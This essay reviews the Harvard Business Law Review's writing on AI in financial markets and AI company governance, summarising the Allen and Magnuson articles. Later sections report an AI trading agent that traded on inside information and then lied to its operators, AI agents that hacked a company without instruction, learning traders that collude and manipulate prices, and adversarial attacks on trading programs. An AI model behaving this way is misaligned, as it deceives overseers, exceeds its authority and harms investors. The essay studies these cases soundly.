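# The Harvard Business Law Review on AI in finance and the governance of AI companies

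## The journal and what it has published on AI

The Harvard Business Law Review (HBLR) is a student-edited journal of business law at Harvard Law School. Students founded it in 2009, had short commentaries online by November 2010 and published the first print issue in 2011. It covers the law of companies, securities, capital markets, banks and bankruptcy, and its work on artificial intelligence (AI) tends toward the same subjects. Two long articles from 2020 and a third from September 2026 deal with AI in financial markets, and a few shorter pieces cover AI policy and how large technology companies absorb smaller ones. HBLR appears to have published no article on who controls OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

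### Editing, peer review and columns

The editors-in-chief in late 2026 are Ben Apple and Clara Nguyen, according to the Harvard Business Law Review's *Organization* page. The journal normally prints two issues per academic year, though Volume 15 had three. It also publishes a series of columns, which are brief commentaries on current events and legal developments. Shorter pieces used to be published under the title Harvard Business Law Review Online, which still appears in older citations.

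The Harvard Business Law Review asks for roughly 15,000 to 20,000 words for print articles, and law professors write most of them. The 2026 article on AI in markets is 62 pages long, while two student columns on AI from November 2025 are 10 and 16 pages. Some professors also write columns, and the columns of Volume 16 continue the print issue's page numbering, so a citation alone may not show whether a piece is a print article or a column.

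At American law reviews, law students choose the articles, check the footnotes and edit the prose. These journals mostly do without the peer review used in most academic fields, in which specialists, often anonymous, advise on whether a manuscript is sound enough to publish. At the Columbia Business Law Review, a typical case, third-year students make up the governing board and second-year students the staff. Authors commonly send a manuscript to many law reviews at once, and an author who has an offer may ask a preferred journal for a quick decision. The Harvard Business Law Review grants these expedited reviews case by case.

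Specialists criticise these articles informally before submission. For example, in the *Harvard Business Law Review*'s Volume 15, Issue 3 (2025), Zohar Goshen, Assaf Hamdani and Dorothy Lund thank eighteen colleagues and the audiences at four workshops and meetings for comments on their article about controlling shareholders. The journal has a faculty advisory board under the corporate law scholar Lucian Bebchuk, and large corporate law firms sponsor it.

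Acceptance by HBLR is therefore weak evidence that experts agree with an article. A print article deserves attention as a sustained argument that cites its sources, and its standing depends on how later scholars receive it. A column is closer to an informed opinion piece, often written by a law student. It can raise a good question early but seldom has room to answer objections.

### Legal and financial terms

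A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of those who run an organisation to act with care and loyalty for its purposes and not their own. Mohsen Manesh explained how these duties work in Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies, in a 2012 column that appears in Harvard Business Law Review's *Corporate Law & Governance* (2025) list. Managers of a Delaware corporation owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders and generally cannot contract out of them. In a limited liability company or a limited partnership, these duties apply by default, but the founding agreement may weaken or remove them.

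In a charity, the duty is owed to the charitable purpose. In *Volume 16, Issue 2* (2026) of the Harvard Business Law Review, Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff argue, for example, that a university may sell investments for nonfinancial reasons only if the sale fits its charitable purpose of research and education and has a reasonable effect on the portfolio in light of that purpose. On their reading, even a trivial divestment would probably breach the duty under current endowment practice. The same law matters for AI because OpenAI began as a charity and later raised money through a for-profit company that the charity controlled.

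Directors' duty of oversight requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's serious risks. In a 2017 HBLR article on self-deleting messages in public companies, Laura Palk found that courts leave shareholders little room to hold directors and officers to account for poor oversight. The main obstacle is the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that directors made a decision honestly and on adequate information. Palk concluded that regulators would have to step in.

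A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The hosts of Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* recount that OpenAI's board announced a move to this form after the failed dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. They describe the form more loosely, as a for-profit that is "supposed to be allowed" to weigh other considerations. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, discusses the large legal difference between "must" and "may" in an interview with Siegenthaler (2026) in *Faculty Features*, an HBLR column. He draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal philosopher who held that a person has a legal duty only if somebody else holds a matching right. Without a right-holder, a manager who is supposed to serve society only has permission to do so, which Hohfeld called a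 privilege. Tallarita thinks many proposals for socially minded companies end up widening that privilege, and so rely on managers' goodwill.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had similarly complained in HBLR in 2014 that scholars urge managers to "do the right thing" while stockholders remain the only group with enforceable rights. Neither man was writing about AI companies, but their point gives a practical test for any company that promises to put a mission before profit, which is to ask who could sue if it broke that promise.

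Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Older systems usually needed a set of labelled examples for each task, but large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, often do not. Jens Frankenreiter and Eric Talley give a small demonstration of this in a study of Delaware law in the Harvard Business Law Review's *Volume 16, Issue 1*. They used large language models as a research tool to find clauses in corporate charters that shield officers from liability. The models reached high accuracy without a specialised training set and saved much of the labour of manual review.

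Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some firms or in some markets spreads and damages the whole financial system. People usually picture it as a chain of bank failures. Schwarcz (2011) argued in a special online edition of HBLR that this picture was becoming less central because companies increasingly raise money directly from capital markets instead of through banks. If he is right, a regulator who watches only banks will miss part of the danger. His argument is relevant to AI because trading programs operate in capital markets.

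The label also has legal consequences. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, depositors with balances above the insurance limit got all their money back under a "systemic risk exception". As Raj Ashar pointed out in a 2025 HBLR essay, such depositors at the much smaller First National Bank of Lindsay took losses. Earlier, in Volume 8, Yair Listokin and Inho Andrew Mun tied systemic risk to fiduciary duty. During the 2008 crisis, healthy firms hurriedly bought failing ones, whose directors owed their duties to shareholders even though a collapse would have hurt everyone else. In a crisis, Listokin and Mun would require directors of a failing, systemically important firm to consider the wider economy. They would also replace the shareholders' merger vote with appraisal rights, which let a shareholder ask a court to set a fair price for the shares.

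### The AI pieces, 2020 to 2026

HBLR's first long article on AI was Hilary Allen's "Driverless Finance", on automation and financial stability, in Volume 10, Issue 1, which the journal posted on 27 March 2020. William Magnuson's "Artificial Financial Intelligence" followed in the next issue, posted on 25 August. According to the abstract in Harvard Business Law Review's *Technology & Innovation* (2025) list, Magnuson argues that AI in finance is dangerous mainly because it will make human error worse. The list has no other title on AI until 2025, though it is incomplete, since it omits Allen's article. By contrast, the journal has published steadily on cryptocurrency and blockchain.

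The journal's next AI piece was "Thicker than Artificial Intelligence," a foreign policy column in *Volume 15 (2024–2025)* by Olivia Schwartz, then a second-year law student. Saudi Arabia is building an AI hub as part of Vision 2030, its national development plan, and Schwartz argues that American investment controls will probably force it to choose between the United States and China. She predicts that it will give up Chinese AI to appease Washington, partly because it announced that it would divest from Chinese AI if the United States required it. The strongest reason for doubt, which Schwartz acknowledges, is the kingdom's habit of hedging between the two powers. Schwartz later became one of the journal's two editors-in-chief for 2025–2026.

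Two more columns by Harvard law students and recent graduates came out in November 2025. Esther Pomerantz's "Implied Licenses in the Age of AI" addresses the dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on material from the open web. Most of the legal argument concerns fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Pomerantz explores a different defence. If website owners have a recognised way to opt out of AI training and do not use it, a court might soon treat that as permission. Publishers would then have to act to keep a right they now hold by default.

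Dennis Ronel's "Regulating AI Power" reads like a policy brief. Ronel argues that the United States is losing ground to China in regulation as well as innovation, and he recommends tighter export controls, modernised intellectual property law and quicker merger review. He starts with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and openly available models he compares with GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. The comparison was already dated when the column appeared, but the case for treating law as an instrument of competition does not depend on it.

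On 3 September 2026 HBLR posted the second issue of Volume 16. It includes Magnuson's "Artificially Intelligent Markets", which covers hedge funds' use of AI and the financial rules that no longer fit that use. Harvard Business Law Review's *Volume 16 (2025-2026)* (2026) also includes columns posted the same day, among them Annabelle Hutchinson's on the "pracquisition", her word for hiring a company's key staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company.

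AI is also a minor topic in other articles. In Volume 15, Issue 1, Talia Gillis examines lenders who charge borrowers based on their willingness to pay as well as their risk of default. She warns that big data and AI could make this practice more common.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the other Harvard publications

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is named in any title in HBLR's recent contents lists, and no abstract there describes an article about either company's structure. The closest match is Ronel's mention of GPT-4-turbo. The lists cover six print issues, comprising *Volume 13, Issue 2* (2024) and all of Volumes 15 and 16. They also cover the online columns of Volumes 15 and 16 and of *Volume 14 (2023–2024)* (2024), which has only one, on corporate separateness. The subject lists for corporate governance and technology, which go back to the journal's early volumes, have no title naming either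 company.

The evidence for Volume 13, Issue 1 and both issues of Volume 14 comes from the subject lists, which are incomplete. This hardly matters for the Volume 13 issue, because it went online in August 2023, three months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and made the company's structure a popular subject for legal scholars. Volume 13 seems to have no online columns, since the archive on the Harvard Business Law Review home page goes straight from Volume 12 to Volume 14. The file numbers of the Volume 16 columns skip from seven to nine, so one piece may be missing from the list. Nothing from Volume 17 had turned up by early December 2026. The search may have missed a column, but it is unlikely to have missed a major article.

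Anyone repeating the search may come across a mislabelled page on the journal's website. The July 2025 issue on consumer contracts is Volume 15, Issue 2, but its page is now headed *Volume 16, Issue 2* (2025), the same heading as the issue with Magnuson's second article.

Other Harvard publications have published a good deal on the control of AI companies, and their names are easy to confuse. The Harvard Business Review, a management magazine from Harvard's business school, differs from HBLR in name by one word. It published Tallarita's December 2023 essay on AI and corporate governance, according to his Harvard Law School faculty page. A reader could easily attribute the essay to HBLR, where he was a co-author in 2020, in the same issue as Allen, and the subject of the 2026 interview.

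The Harvard Law Review is a student journal at the law school that covers all fields of law. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, another student journal there, specialises in technology. Both have published work on the governance of AI companies, and neither helps edit HBLR.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance is the easiest to mistake for HBLR because the two are connected. The Forum is a website of the school's Program on Corporate Governance, where academics and practising lawyers post short pieces and summaries of longer work. HBLR is a partner of that Program, and several Program members sit on HBLR's advisory board. The same research can appear in both places. For example, HBLR published Bobby Reddy's article on private equity loans in November 2025, sixteen months after he posted a version of it on the Forum. But a Forum post on OpenAI is not an HBLR publication,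 and HBLR's editors may not have seen it.

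## Two articles of 2020 on AI in finance

HBLR's two long articles of 2020 on AI in finance both start from the worry that financial firms were handing decisions to programs that few people understood. Allen (2020), in *Driverless Finance*, wanted regulators to vet such programs before firms used them. Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, however, thought that existing law gave regulators enough power and that they mainly lacked information. Allen's issue also contains *Self-Driving Corporations?*, a 30-page essay on how AI may make company law more regulatory, but it is about companies in general, not finance.

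### Allen on automated finance

Allen compares the public to bystanders near a driverless car. Carmakers test these cars at length because a crash can injure people who never chose to ride in one. A financial crisis also causes unemployment, poverty and worse health among people who took no part in the trading, yet the automation of finance had prompted much less concern about safety. She says she is making only one side of the case because others had already described the benefits.

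She examines four kinds of business. In robo-investing, a customer fills in an online questionnaire and a program assigns a risk profile and a matching portfolio. A survey by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that most firms used only five to eight profiles. If millions of customers hold much the same assets, their buying can inflate a bubble and their selling can burst it. Falling prices then force investors with debts to sell other assets, which pushes those prices down too. Allen calls this "correlation by algorithm". This correlation also undermines the theory behind many of these services, because spreading money across assets protects an investor only while the assets do not all fall together.

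In marketplace lending, platforms such as Prosper and LendingClub use programs to approve borrowers, and outside investors supply the money. The investors know little about individual loans, so they rely on the programs' ratings. If a program overlooks a weakness that many borrowers share, those borrowers may all default at once. Investors cannot demand early repayment, which makes an ordinary bank run unlikely. But they can stop funding new loans, and small businesses that depend on renewing their loans would then lose their credit.

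High-frequency trading programs hold assets for milliseconds to minutes, too briefly for a person to step in when something goes wrong. Competition for speed also discourages programmers from writing code to handle unlikely events, since every extra line slows the program down. The best-known failure is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Allen concedes that no such episode had yet done irreversible damage to the financial system.

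Her last example is the sale of digital tokens, which run on smart contracts. These are programs, stored on a ledger shared among many computers, that carry out an agreement automatically once they receive certain data. Allen imagines ordinary securities in this form, such as a bank bond that turns into shares if the bank's capital falls below a set level. (For many such bonds, the level was 5.125% of risk-weighted assets.) If a glitch in the bank's own model produced a falsely low capital figure, the contract would convert the bond at once. Investors would take this as a sign that the bank was in trouble and stop lending to it.

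With a paper contract, somebody would have to carry out the conversion and could check the figure first. Undoing an automated conversion would require approval from a majority of the computers that approve transactions on the ledger, and on an open ledger it may be hard to find out who runs them. Courts and central banks have often relaxed contracts to stop a crisis from spreading, and Allen fears that they would lose this option. A simple program that follows a fixed rule would do the same damage without AI, so part of her case concerns automation more than machine learning.

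People can make these problems worse by accepting a computer's output without checking it, especially when they profit from doing so. After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to build a culture in which bankers considered the harm their risks might do to others. Such a culture relies on praise and embarrassment, which have no effect on a program, and Allen expects staff to feel less responsible for decisions they have delegated to one. Her evidence for this is weaker than her evidence for the market effects, and consists mostly of general psychology and a concern raised at a 2016 conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

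### Regulation before proof of harm

Allen admits that many of these businesses were still small and that none had been through a recession. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, had found no compelling risk to financial stability from new financial technology. She gives two reasons for acting anyway. First, a rescue after a crisis comes late and creates problems of its own, as when the low interest rates that followed 2008 encouraged investors to buy riskier assets. Second, intervening becomes more difficult over time, because an established industry has more political power and a finished technology is harder to change.

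Allen's form of precaution is a presumption that the benefits of regulation exceed the costs, even if nobody can measure those benefits. It does not require a firm to prove that its product is safe. A sceptic could reply that nobody can measure the lost innovation either. Allen answers that financial stability should come first when it conflicts with efficiency or investor protection, because it benefits the largest group of people. Readers who reject that ranking have less reason to accept the presumption.

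Allen's main proposal is preapproval. A developer would submit a new financial program to the regulator with stress tests and an account of its possible effects on the wider system. Allen expects some firms to simplify or abandon products they could not explain. Regulators could run the program in a test mode and observe its responses, so they would not need the source code, which even experts struggle to interpret. Smart contracts would need a circuit breaker so that a regulator or arbitrator could pause them in an emergency. They might also have to run on ledgers with known operators who could reverse mistakes.

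Machine learning is harder to regulate this way, since even its programmers cannot fully explain its results. Allen would begin with a general principle that such programs be as predictable and explainable as the technology allows. They would also need training for crises. Driverless cars can learn about rare events gradually from data collected across a fleet, but a financial crisis may come decades after the previous one and leave no time to learn. She therefore suggests war games, in which regulators simulate a crisis and firms' programs practise reacting to it and to one another. She acknowledges that programs trained on the same scenarios may behave even more alike. To counter this, she proposes revising the scenarios regularly and concentrating on how the programs interact, but she offers no evidence that this would be enough.

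After approval, regulators would examine whether a firm's managers could supervise and correct its programs. Allen borrows the idea of ethics review boards from a 2019 framework by Singapore's data protection authority. Firms might also have to keep an audit trail or record all the data a program received, so that investigators could reconstruct a failure. Because this could be very expensive, she would adjust the requirements to a firm's size and the harm it could cause.

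The plan assumes that programmers work for firms under a financial stability regulator, and Allen concedes that many do not. Technology companies had begun to offer financial services, and loose groups of anonymous programmers created some tokens. Her fallback is for regulators to make it costly for banks to hold smart contracts that do not meet regulatory standards, for instance by requiring more capital against them. A product that spread widely outside regulated firms could still cause trouble. Agencies would also have to hire programmers and data scientists, who are expensive. Allen later developed the case for precaution in a book with the same title, *Driverless Finance*.

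### Magnuson on human error

Magnuson thinks the main danger of AI in finance is that it will magnify people's mistakes when they choose data, use the results and react to one another. Much of the writing about AI, as he reads it, instead treats the technology as dangerous because it works so well. He accepts that AI is useful. Monzo, a British financial company, used machine learning to cut the fraud rate on its prepaid cards from 0.84% to less than 0.01% in six months. In surveys he cites, the share of hedge funds using AI or machine learning was 20% in 2017 and 56% a year later.

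The first problem is that these programs learn from past data. Magnuson imagines one trained on data from 1995 to 2000, during the boom in internet companies. It might well have recommended Pets.com, which raised $82 million in 2000 and went bankrupt nine months later. If many firms relied on such programs, money would keep flowing to the last period's winners. A bubble could grow larger or take longer to burst, and other industries would struggle to raise capital. Similarly, if past discrimination gave minority borrowers low credit scores, a lending program may reproduce the pattern. Removing race from the data will not help if names or addresses reveal it.

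Magnuson adds that markets differ from the tasks at which AI had done best. A cancer scan has a right answer, but a share price depends on what other people believe, and a profitable pattern tends to disappear once enough traders know about it. This is in tension with his fear that AI will prolong existing trends. Traders who copy a trend may extend it or end it, and he does not say when to expect each outcome, though the size of the danger depends on which occurs.

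The second problem is excessive trust. A banker who receives a figure from a model that nobody can explain has little basis for rejecting it. The figure also becomes an anchor for later discussion, much as a seller's asking price influences estimates of a house's value. Managers also have a career incentive to follow the model, because they can blame it if they lose money but would have to justify a loss after overriding it.

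The figure may still rest on a coincidence. In Magnuson's example of overfitting, a program that has data only on Apple and Kodak infers that companies beginning with "A" succeed and those beginning with "K" go bankrupt. One researcher told Magnuson that he distrusts any product said to be more than 87% accurate from data alone, but this rule of thumb cannot hold for every task. Magnuson's evidence for excessive trust comes mostly from general psychology, though he also cites research in which people rated algorithms above humans at financial decisions.

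The third problem, which he calls echo effects, arises because investors try to predict one another as well as the world. Software is much easier to copy than a person's judgement, so many firms may end up with similar programs that make the same mistake. Different programs can also influence one another, as when one lender's refusal enters the data that other lenders use and leads to more refusals.

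The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Magnuson. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a data error at one fund pushes it up by $1. Programs at other funds treat any rise as a sign that their competitors expect further gains, and each buys enough to raise the price by a tenth of the last rise. With eight such funds, the next rise is 80 cents, the one after it is 64 cents, and the price settles at $105. With eleven funds, the next rises are $1.10 and $1.21, and after ten rounds the price is above $118. Adding three funds with the same strategy makes each rise larger than the last instead of smaller, at least until other investors decide the share is too expensive and sell.

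Two booksellers on Amazon produced a real spiral of this kind in 2011. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller's program set the price of a book on fly genetics at 99.83% of its rival's price, while the rival's program charged 127% of the first seller's. Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27. At that rate a $100 book passes $20 million in about 52 rounds, and the actual book reached $23,698,655.93 before a seller noticed. Allen mentions the case in a footnote to show how lenders' programs might react to one another's interest rates. It shows that simple pricing rules can drive a price to an absurd level when they react to each other, but active buyers and sellers of shares would normally resist such a price much sooner.

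### Magnuson on existing law and self-regulation

Magnuson argues that regulators should pursue the goals they already have. To keep lending fair, they can use existing laws against discrimination, but they will need ways to audit programs for factors that stand in for race or sex. They can also require firms to tell investors about the risks of AI. To keep markets efficient, they should look for mispricing, manipulation and collusion. He imagines mortgage lenders whose programs learn that when one raises its rate, the others follow, so borrowers pay more even though the lenders never made an agreement.

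For systemic risk, Magnuson relies on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to respond to emerging threats. He would let regulators stress-test AI systems by feeding them invented data and studying the results. He also warns that outside suppliers of models or data could become important to the whole financial system even though they are not financial firms.

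Magnuson expects self-regulation to limit the risks of AI much better than government enforcement, since firms know their own systems and employ more of the experts. He wants more than voluntary promises, and his model is FINRA, which brokers must join and which can expel them. But knowing its own program does not let a firm predict how its rivals' programs will react, and echo effects come from that interaction. Allen argues that even an unusually public-spirited programmer cannot guard against systemic risk without confidential information about other firms, which regulators can often demand. Magnuson suggests that firms may need to cooperate, but he does not explain why competitors would share their trading secrets.

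Magnuson answers the objection that AI only mirrors human flaws and needs no special treatment. He argues that a program's errors spread faster, that manipulators can fool it in ways that would not fool a person, and that people's excessive trust in it is a new risk. He largely agrees with another objection, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and thinks companies usually judge the benefits better than officials do. But he adds that regulators still have to protect the market and can improve the balance by reducing the risks.

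The remaining objection is that AI may improve so quickly that regulators must act before they have firm evidence. Magnuson responds that early rules can stifle innovation and waste effort on technology that never arrives or turns out differently. He adds that waiting can be prudent if it gives everyone time to learn. He admits that this answer assumes the most extreme predictions about AI are implausible.

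### Where the two disagree

The two authors hardly debate each other. Magnuson mainly rejects the precaution urged by people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who feared machines more capable than humans. Allen's case for precaution rests only on the danger of a faulty model combined with a fast contract. Magnuson cites her article to support his own warning about echo effects, but he never addresses her reasons for acting early.

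Allen and Magnuson agree on many of the risks. Both expect similar programs with similar data to act the same way at the same time, people to trust the programs too much, and rare events to be missing from the training data. Allen says more about contracts that nobody can stop, while Magnuson covers discrimination, collusion and deliberate manipulation, which Allen mostly leaves aside.

The two articles differ most on when regulators should act, which depends mainly on whether regulators learn anything useful by waiting. In consumer lending and fraud detection they often do, because defaults and false alarms show up in ordinary data. Calm years reveal much less about how programs will behave in a panic, so Allen has the better argument on systemic risk. But that argument supports testing more clearly than licensing, because a regulator could approve twenty programs that each look sound and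 still face a crash when all twenty sell together. War games address that problem directly, whereas approving products one at a time only partly does.

Allen wants public agencies to take the lead, while Magnuson wants firms to take the lead and agencies to check on them. Both plans need agencies to have technical skills that they did not have. Magnuson is inconsistent about regulators' skills. He writes that they lack the deep knowledge of machine learning that stress tests would require, but concludes that they are "properly equipped" for the challenge.

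### Assumptions from before large language models

Allen and Magnuson both made their arguments in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Allen published *Regulating the Development of Driverless Finance* (2019) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in May, and Magnuson posted a draft, *Artificial Financial Intelligence* (2019), in June.

Allen assumed that programs work with statistical data points while people understand markets through stories, and that programs would struggle to see the big picture for the foreseeable future. Large language models can now process news, company reports and central bank statements directly. She had asked whether a reassuring announcement would calm an automated market. Programs can now interpret the announcement, but how they would trade on it in a panic is still uncertain. She also wrote that no technology existed to teach a machine learning program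 not to repeat a mistake. Developers now routinely correct models through further training or plain-language instructions, although the corrections do not always hold.

Magnuson described programs that learn a particular task from data that a firm's own staff select. A bank that uses a general language model has much less control over the training data, so bad data becomes partly the supplier's problem. He also wrote that machines with wide-ranging, humanlike abilities did not exist and that AI in finance was limited and experimental. His thesis depends on that claim more than Allen's does, because he ranked human error above superior machine intelligence as a concern partly because he thought such intelligence was remote. But excessive trust and echo effects can also occur with strong models. A better model gives people more reason to defer to it, and many firms may rent the same one. Allen's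 self-converting bond does not depend on how capable AI is.

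## How the 2020 articles were used, and Magnuson's second article in 2026

In 2020, Magnuson claimed that AI in finance was limited and experimental. By 2026, another author had quoted his description of AI and treated it as out of date, and Magnuson had published a second HBLR article in which he found the existing legal framework inadequate.

### How later authors cited the two articles

In *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (2022), Fletcher and Le drew on both articles to argue that American financial regulation leaves gaps in the oversight of AI. In the paper's first eight pages, twelve footnotes cite Magnuson and two cite Allen. Most of the Magnuson footnotes support background points, for example that banks use machine learning to make credit decisions and fight fraud, that the technology develops faster than lawmakers can respond, and that AI fits poorly into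 existing legal categories.

Fletcher and Le write that merely applying existing rules to AI is unlikely to give regulators the oversight they want. In a footnote, they cite Magnuson with "But see", the signal American lawyers use for a source that contradicts the statement in the text. They do not address his reasons in the footnote. They also disagree with him about remedies. They caution against relying on self-regulation, which Magnuson had expected to work better than government enforcement, and would concentrate on the people who develop the programs and the data that go into them.

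Fletcher and Le cite Allen approvingly for the claim that unchecked AI can cause new and greater harm, and again where they call for new forms of oversight and for someone to be liable when things go wrong. Neither footnote discusses her proposal that regulators approve programs in advance, so Fletcher and Le use her work more to describe the problem than to support their solution.

In *Artificial Insider*, a student note in Georgetown's online criminal law review, Manabat (2026) uses Magnuson to show how far AI has come. Manabat opens with Magnuson's 2020 statement that machines with complicated motives and wide-ranging capacities did not exist, and responds that they undeniably do now. The note does not discuss the rest of Magnuson's argument. Manabat then argues that existing law does not fully cover the risk of insider trading by AI systems.

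Two works are too few to measure influence, and anyone counting citations would have to check them by hand because similar names and titles are easy to confuse. Manabat's footnote mistakenly calls the journal the Harvard Business Review, and Allen's later book has the same title as her article.

### Hedge funds as the driver

Magnuson's second article, "Artificially Intelligent Markets", covers stock exchanges, derivatives and currency trading. In the abstract published by the Harvard Business Law Review, he accepts that AI can make prices more accurate and trading faster and more efficient, but argues that it also creates vulnerabilities that could do serious harm across the financial system. He identifies hedge funds as the main driver of the change and describes them as early adopters of financial technology in an opaque and lightly regulated industry.

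Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. American law exempts them from many of the rules that protect ordinary investors in mutual funds, on the theory that their clients can look after themselves. That reasoning doesn't apply to other people in the market, who could lose money if a fund's program set off a crash. Funds also have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, since competitors could copy them.

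The best available figures suggest that funds built around AI are still a small part of the hedge fund industry. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), they accounted for roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of American hedge fund assets from 2014 to 2020. Their share rose sharply from 2021 and reached about 1.2% to 1.4% in 2022 through 2024. The researchers counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques.

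These numbers measure something different from the survey Magnuson cited in 2020, in which 56% of hedge funds used AI or machine learning. A fund whose analysts use a program to summarise company reports could count as a user in a survey without being AI-driven in the database. The database also misses funds that do not advertise their methods. Assets are an imperfect measure of influence on prices, because a fund that replaces its portfolio every day trades far more than one of the same size that holds its shares for years. Magnuson may therefore be right about hedge funds, but the data on assets do not establish it.

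Whether the funds use similar methods matters as much as how many use AI. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024) obtained information from six funds, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater, and noted that they had different structures and used AI in different ways. These differences should make them less likely to all sell at once, although six funds cannot represent the whole industry.

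### Flash crashes, adversarial attacks and insider trading

Magnuson gives three examples of the harm AI could do in markets. The first is a flash crash, and the 2010 crash shows how one can happen even with simple programs. American regulators found that one large investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts tied to the level of the stock market. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

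A five-second halt in futures trading stopped the fall in that market. This supports circuit breakers, but the crash is weak evidence about machine learning, since the selling program followed a fixed rule. A learning program might recognise that prices had become absurd and buy. It might also have learned from earlier falls that selling first works best, and if many programs had learned the same, they would make the crash worse.

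An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a program's input that causes a large mistake. Magnuson (2019) had already explained the idea in the *Los Angeles Times*, using a study in which a few stickers on a stop sign kept an image-recognition program from recognising it. He warned that someone could spread financial information known to make investment programs make mistakes, or alter data to hide fraud.

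Tiny changes to a program's inputs can matter because they add up. Suppose a program adds up 1,000 market signals, then buys a share if the total is above zero and sells one if it is below. If the total is 5, the program buys. If an attacker lowers every signal by 0.01, which nobody would notice in any single signal, the total falls by 10 to −5 and the program sells. A real attacker could seldom reach so many signals, and moving market prices costs money. But a few signals might be enough if the program gives them a lot of weight.

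*Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech by Jonathan Hall for the Bank of England, applied the same idea to financial stability. Hall asked whether a tiny price change, accidental or malicious, could turn a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person can see when a program has misread an altered picture, but with prices it would be very difficult to tell an error from a sound reaction to a pattern that humans cannot see. Hall pointed out that developers can make programs more resistant by training them on known attacks. A trader who has to decide within seconds whether to switch off a program would still find it hard to tell whether the program had made an error.

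The third example is insider trading. American law on it grew out of Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud that does not mention insider trading. Manabat explains that company insiders who have important unpublished information must either disclose it or refrain from trading. Since a 1997 Supreme Court decision, outsiders also break the law if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. In both situations, a court looks for someone who owed a duty and broke it.

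An AI system could trade on inside information without anyone telling it to. In a 2024 study, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trading agent in a controlled test. Under pressure, GPT-4 traded on inside information and then deceived its operators about it. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the researchers designed the test to provoke misconduct, the result shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often today's trading systems would do it. Manabat recommends that brokers and investment advisers write their own policies for this risk rather than wait for new law.

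### Assumptions about intent and responsibility

Magnuson argues that the legal framework relies on outdated assumptions about how markets are structured and who the main actors are. The law on market manipulation illustrates the problem with the assumption about actors. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) explains that regulators and private plaintiffs must prove both intent and a manipulative act, and that either may be difficult to prove for some AI programs. A firm might instruct a program only to make money, and the program might learn that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour. The firm would not have intended manipulation, and courts have no settled way to attribute intent to software.

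Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, raises the same problem in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, written after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. He asks what could replace proof of intent if no person is behind a financial crime. One candidate is negligence, under which a firm would be liable if it had failed to test or supervise its program with reasonable care. That would solve much of the problem, but courts and regulators would first need to decide how much testing is reasonable for a program that keeps learning.

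The assumption about market structure is harder to fix. Financial regulators mostly supervise one firm at a time, but separately controlled trading systems can each behave lawfully and still endanger the market if they depend on the same models, signals or constraints. Lincoln Booth, a law student at Oxford, examines this problem in British and European law in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026). Booth notes that the problem is older than AI, although more advanced trading programs may make it worse.

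### Experiments with AI traders

Economists have tested some of these fears by letting AI programs trade in simulated markets. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earned the most. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) reports that such programs found ways to collude and to manipulate prices for profit. This can reduce liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price.

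A made-up example shows why collusion is profitable. Two trading programs both calculate correctly that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1, and for simplicity both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each earns $16,000. If they collude and each buys 3,000, the price rises by only $6 and each earns $18,000. The price then reflects half of the $12 difference instead of two thirds, so other investors rely on a less accurate price.

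Each program would have an incentive to cheat, because it could earn $20,250 in a round by buying 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000. Goldstein and his co-authors have found two ways restraint can still survive. The programs may learn that aggressive trading leads the others to trade aggressively later, which wipes out the gain. Or they may try aggressive trading, lose money through bad luck, and never try it again. Better training might prevent the second, but it could strengthen the first, because a more capable program is better at anticipating retaliation.

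Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" in an earlier paper by Goldstein and two colleagues. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages, although the abstract stated that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the law, since a price-fixing case normally needs an agreement. But that requirement is also a reason not to rely on existing law, because if programs can reach the same result as a cartel without an agreement, investors bear similar costs and may have no legal remedy.

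Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes how well-informed AI speculators that plan ahead could coordinate to exploit positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. The speculators can buy first, wait for these investors to push the price higher, and sell to them before it drops. The echo effects Magnuson described in 2020 came from programs copying one another by mistake, whereas some of these programs would profit from causing such effects.

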